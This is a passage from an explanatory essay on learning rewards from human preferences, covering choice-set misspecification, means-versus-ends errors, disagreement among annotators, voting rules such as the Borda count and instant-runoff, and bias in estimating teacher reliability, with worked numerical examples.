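A learner can also be wrong about what a person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packets will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

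In the simulations, a person showed a robot a route across a grid containing lava, and the robot had a mistaken list of the routes the person could have shown. The table gives the average loss compared with a robot that had the right list. Each row covers 24 trials.

| The robot's mistake | Could the person show the best route? | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| It leaves out real options | Yes | 0.04 |
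| It adds imaginary options | Yes | −0.04 |
| It does both | Yes | −0.001 |
| It adds imaginary options | No | 0.23 |
| It does both | No | 2.06 |

The first two rows cancel because swapping the real list with the assumed one turns either mistake into the other. The median loss was zero in every row, so the large average in the last row comes from a few very large losses. In one example, all the routes the person could show were long and crossed lava, so they picked the least bad. The robot assumed the alternatives were all shorter and had less lava, so it concluded that the person wanted to walk a long way through lava. Freedman, Shah and Dragan suggest that designers should err towards assuming too many options, because a list that includes all the real ones keeps the robot from inferring the exact opposite of what the person wants, as long as the person had a real choice.

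Each question in a hidden-utility bandit names both items, which mostly avoids the problem. The problem would return if the agent also learned from choices people make without being asked.

### Mistaking means for ends

Hong and colleagues measured errors in the inferred reward itself, and warned that in some environments small errors can lead to very bad behaviour. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) has since described such an environment. People often choose things for what they lead to. For example, someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may dislike vegetables but want to be healthy. An assistant that misses this will cook more vegetables instead of looking for healthier ice cream.

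Their model has three states. The agent starts in an ordinary state worth 0, and each attempt to leave has a small chance of success, say 1%. When it succeeds, it reaches a "means" state worth −1, where it can stay or move on to an "end" state worth, say, 1,000. From the end it returns to the start. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 999, or about 9.8 per step.

Suppose the learned reward gives the means 50 instead of −1, because people always seemed pleased when the agent got there. By this measure, staying at the means earns 50 per step, while a full cycle earns only 1,050/102, or about 10.3. The agent therefore stays there forever and actually earns −1 per step, the worst result possible. This happens whenever the learned reward for the means is above about 9.9, or 1% of the value of the end.

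Marklund and colleagues also prove that a standard reward learner can make this mistake. If people judge short clips of behaviour partly by where the behaviour leads, but the learner assumes they judge only what happens in the clip, the learner can treat prospects as rewards. The theorems about severe misalignment cover only this three-state example, which depends on an end the agent can rarely reach and a means it can repeat any number of times.

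The arms of a hidden-utility bandit are always available and pulling one doesn't lead to a new state, so the agent can't get stuck this way. But a professor might prefer benchmark papers because they prepare the student to understand application papers later. The model can't represent this reason, so the system would record the preference as higher utility for benchmark papers, and might recommend them forever without moving on to application papers.

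### When the teachers want different things

Suppose the system now serves a reading group and asks its members to compare papers. Half of them value application papers at 8, benchmark papers at 4.5 and theory papers at 1. The other half swap the values for application and theory papers. Everyone has a β of 0.5. The first half pick application papers over theory papers 97% of the time and the second half 3% of the time, so the pooled answers split evenly. The pooled answers about the other two pairs also split evenly, so the system infers that all three types are equally good.

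This is correct on average, since each type and each conference is worth 4.5 to the group. But if the system could make separate recommendations, it could send the first half to ICLR, worth 6.6 to them, and the second half to AAAI, worth 5.9, for an average of 6.25. The system can't distinguish the two halves from people tossing coins, because both would produce the same percentages. Asking each person the same question twice would reveal the difference. If each answer is a fresh draw, a member of either half would repeat their choice between application and theory papers 94% of the time, compared with half the time for someone tossing a coin.

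Freedman and colleagues cite Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, as proving that a single Boltzmann model can't represent a mixture of Boltzmann models. The theorem proves this only for some mixtures. A single model with all the utilities equal fits the reading group perfectly, but none fits the earlier example that pooled a β = 5 teacher with a β = 0 teacher. The log odds in that example are 0.9 for the 0.5 item over the worthless one, 1.1 for the 2 item over the 0.5 item, and 1.1 for the 2 item over the worthless one. In a single Boltzmann model the first two would add up to the third, but here they add up to 2.0.

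Even when one model fits, it may rank the wrong option higher. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. For the others, this information can make college affordable. Suppose it is worth −1 to 80% of users and 20 to the rest, an average of 3.2. If everyone has a β of 1, users choose to include it in only about 42% of answers. A learner that assumes one shared utility function infers a value of about −0.3 and leaves the information out.

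Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's answers but that the learner doesn't see. Here it is the user's income, but it could also be the day of the week or how an annotator understood the instructions. They prove that when there is hidden context, no method can always correctly rank options by average utility from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

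### A vote nobody called

The standard method instead learns the result of an election under a voting rule called the Borda count. At the best fit, each item's predicted win rate against the alternatives equals its actual win rate, so the items with the highest win rates get the highest scores. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the underlying equation back to Zermelo. They note that the rule favours broadly acceptable options over ones that some people love and others hate, which can mean favouring bland answers.

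The result of a Borda count depends on which alternatives are included. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, two groups of equal size value one answer at 6 and 3, and another at 1 and 9. The second answer has the higher average, 5 against 4.5, and narrowly wins a direct comparison. If the learner adds a third answer that both groups value at 2, the first answer overtakes the second, with a score of 0.62 against 0.55, even though the new answer is neither group's favourite.

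So if the teachers in a hidden-utility bandit disagree, the query profile could determine which arm looks best. If the teachers shared a utility function and the agent's model of them was right, the profile would affect only how quickly the agent learned. In chatbot training, the problem can arise by accident because a language model may produce many versions of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues explain that these near-copies can also change the scores of other answers.

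People can also manipulate the vote. An annotator whose favourite answer has one serious rival can claim to prefer even terrible answers to that rival, which lowers the rival's win rate and helps the favourite. Teachers in a hidden-utility bandit can't misreport their preferences in this way.

### Recording who said what

A learner can do better if it knows which answers came from the same person. Shirali and colleagues show that pairs of answers from the same person are enough to estimate how much people's gaps vary, which allows an approximate correction to the standard method. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), separate pairwise comparisons can't identify hidden types of annotator, but rankings of three or more options may. This is consistent with Shirali and colleagues' result, since ranking three options amounts to three comparisons by one person.

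An exact correction is possible if someone from every group answers every question. Suppose two equal groups have gaps of 1 and −3 between a pair of answers, so the average gap is −1. With β = 1, one person from each group answers, and both choose the first answer 3.5% of the time and the second 25.6% of the time. The log odds of the first result against the second are −2, the sum of the gaps, and dividing by the number of groups gives the correct average of −1. Pooling the answers would give about −0.45.

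This method discards the 71% of questions on which the groups disagree. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three groups, any method of their type that reliably finds the best policy must discard the questions on which groups disagree. They suggest training a separate reward model for each group and averaging the results, which uses all the data but takes more computing.

They choose the average partly because comparisons don't reveal anyone's overall level of utility. A rule that helps the worst-off group requires those levels to identify the group, but a weighted average ranks the options in the same order whatever the levels are.

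The average is still affected by the ambiguity of scale. The learner can't conclude that one group cares ten times as much as another without assuming something about how reliable each group is.

### Acting on disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that the reward model should give each answer a range of possible utilities instead of a single score. In one version, the model learns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer, and predicts that answer a beats answer b with probability

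$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large σ suggests that people judge the answer differently for reasons the model can't see.

They tested this on a dataset in which some annotators had judged how helpful chatbot answers were and others how harmless. They then used jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model trained on all the data preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. A model that learned a range of scores for each answer, and used one near the bottom, did so only 13% of the time, though its accuracy about helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. The improvement came from the cautious scoring, since the same model without it preferred the harmful answer 32% of the time.

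The same caution would make the college chatbot worse. Information about Pell Grants is worth either −1 or 20, so a model that uses only the lower value will leave it out. We still need a way to decide whose view should count when people disagree.

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue that this is a question for social choice theory, since pooling people's feedback is already a way of making a collective decision. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, proposes a way to make that decision openly. It has three stages:

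1. The developers learn a small set of basic reward functions from many people's comparisons. They describe each person by the weight that person gives to each function, so adding someone new may take as few as ten comparisons.
2. When a language model has to answer a question, it writes several candidate answers. A jury of these personal reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner.
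3. As values change, the developers question new people and add them to the jury, without relearning the basic functions.

Freedman mainly uses instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the answer with the fewest first-choice votes. Under this rule, adding near-copies of an answer doesn't change the outcome. In a trial with simulated jurors from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, the jury's make-up and the voting rule could each substantially change the result.

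The third stage saves a lot of work, but it can't capture a new concern that the original basic functions don't reflect. Voting also ignores how much people care. With only two options, instant-runoff voting is the same as majority rule, so a representative jury would still vote against mentioning Pell Grants. The advantage is that people could see how the decision was made and argue for a different jury or rule.

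In *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) warn of a "fragile consensus", in which a system favours answers whose lead may be only noise. Their method looks for the policy with the best worst-case result across all sets of preference percentages within a chosen distance of the observed ones. For a single pair of answers, a 51% majority could disappear at a distance of 0.0002 by their measure, but an 82% majority only at 0.26. In tests on summarising text, language-model judges preferred the method's results to those of a non-robust method in five of six set-ups. The method protects against errors in the percentages, but it wouldn't help a minority that is outnumbered by a wide margin.

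### Evidence or authority?

Whether disagreement is an error depends on why developers consult people. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three reasons. Annotators may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider, in which case the designers can overrule them freely. They may provide evidence about some fact, such as whether an answer is true or whether most people would find it offensive. Or they may have authority, as representatives of the public, to help decide what the system should do.

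Designers have reason to believe an expert only to the extent that the expert is knowledgeable, but a representative's decision gives them a reason to act even if they disagree with it. Coyne compares annotators who act as representatives to a "mini-legislature". A single annotator doesn't have this authority, but a representative group might if the designers agree to be bound by its decisions.

If annotators are evidence about a fact, developers should choose well-informed people and treat agreement between them as a good sign. If annotators are authorities, developers should choose a representative sample and shouldn't expect its members to agree. The wording of the question also matters, since asking whether an answer is true invites evidence, while asking whether the system should be able to give it invites a decision.

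The hidden-utility bandit treats its teachers' answers as evidence about a utility function that exists independently of the teachers. β measures how closely a teacher's answers follow that function, and the agent asks whichever teacher is most informative. This makes sense when professors are judging what is relevant to one student's research, but it would be a strange way to run a vote, because the agent could hear mainly from one person and give everyone else's answers less weight.

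Coyne recommends splitting annotation into parts and using the model that suits each. The reading group could ask a professor which papers contain errors and let its members decide what kind of paper they want to read. The parts can't always be fully separated, since a professor's idea of an important paper may combine knowledge with taste.

### Who gets asked?

Freedman and colleagues warn that a teacher's seniority, education or cultural background could bias estimates of β. An agent that relied on biased estimates would rarely ask some groups for feedback and might miss important perspectives. Prices could have a similar effect if experts charge more because they come from privileged groups.

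A small change to the reading group shows how this could happen. Suppose 80% of members prefer application papers and 20% prefer theory papers. To estimate β, the agent has to know which of two items is better. If it uses the majority's preference, members of the minority seem to be wrong 97% of the time. Since β can't be negative, the agent concludes that they answer at random. It then stops asking them, so it never collects the answers that might have changed that conclusion.

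Freedman and colleagues suggest setting fairness rules for how the agent distributes its questions and auditing the estimates of β for bias. Fairness rules aren't enough by themselves. Even if a rule reserves one question in five for the minority, an agent that estimates their β as zero will learn nothing from their answers.

An audit could ask people the same question twice. Members of the minority would repeat their choice 94% of the time, just as the majority would, so they aren't answering at random. But someone who is consistently mistaken would also pass this test. To tell a mistake from a different preference, the auditors would need other evidence, such as whether people change their answers after reading the papers.
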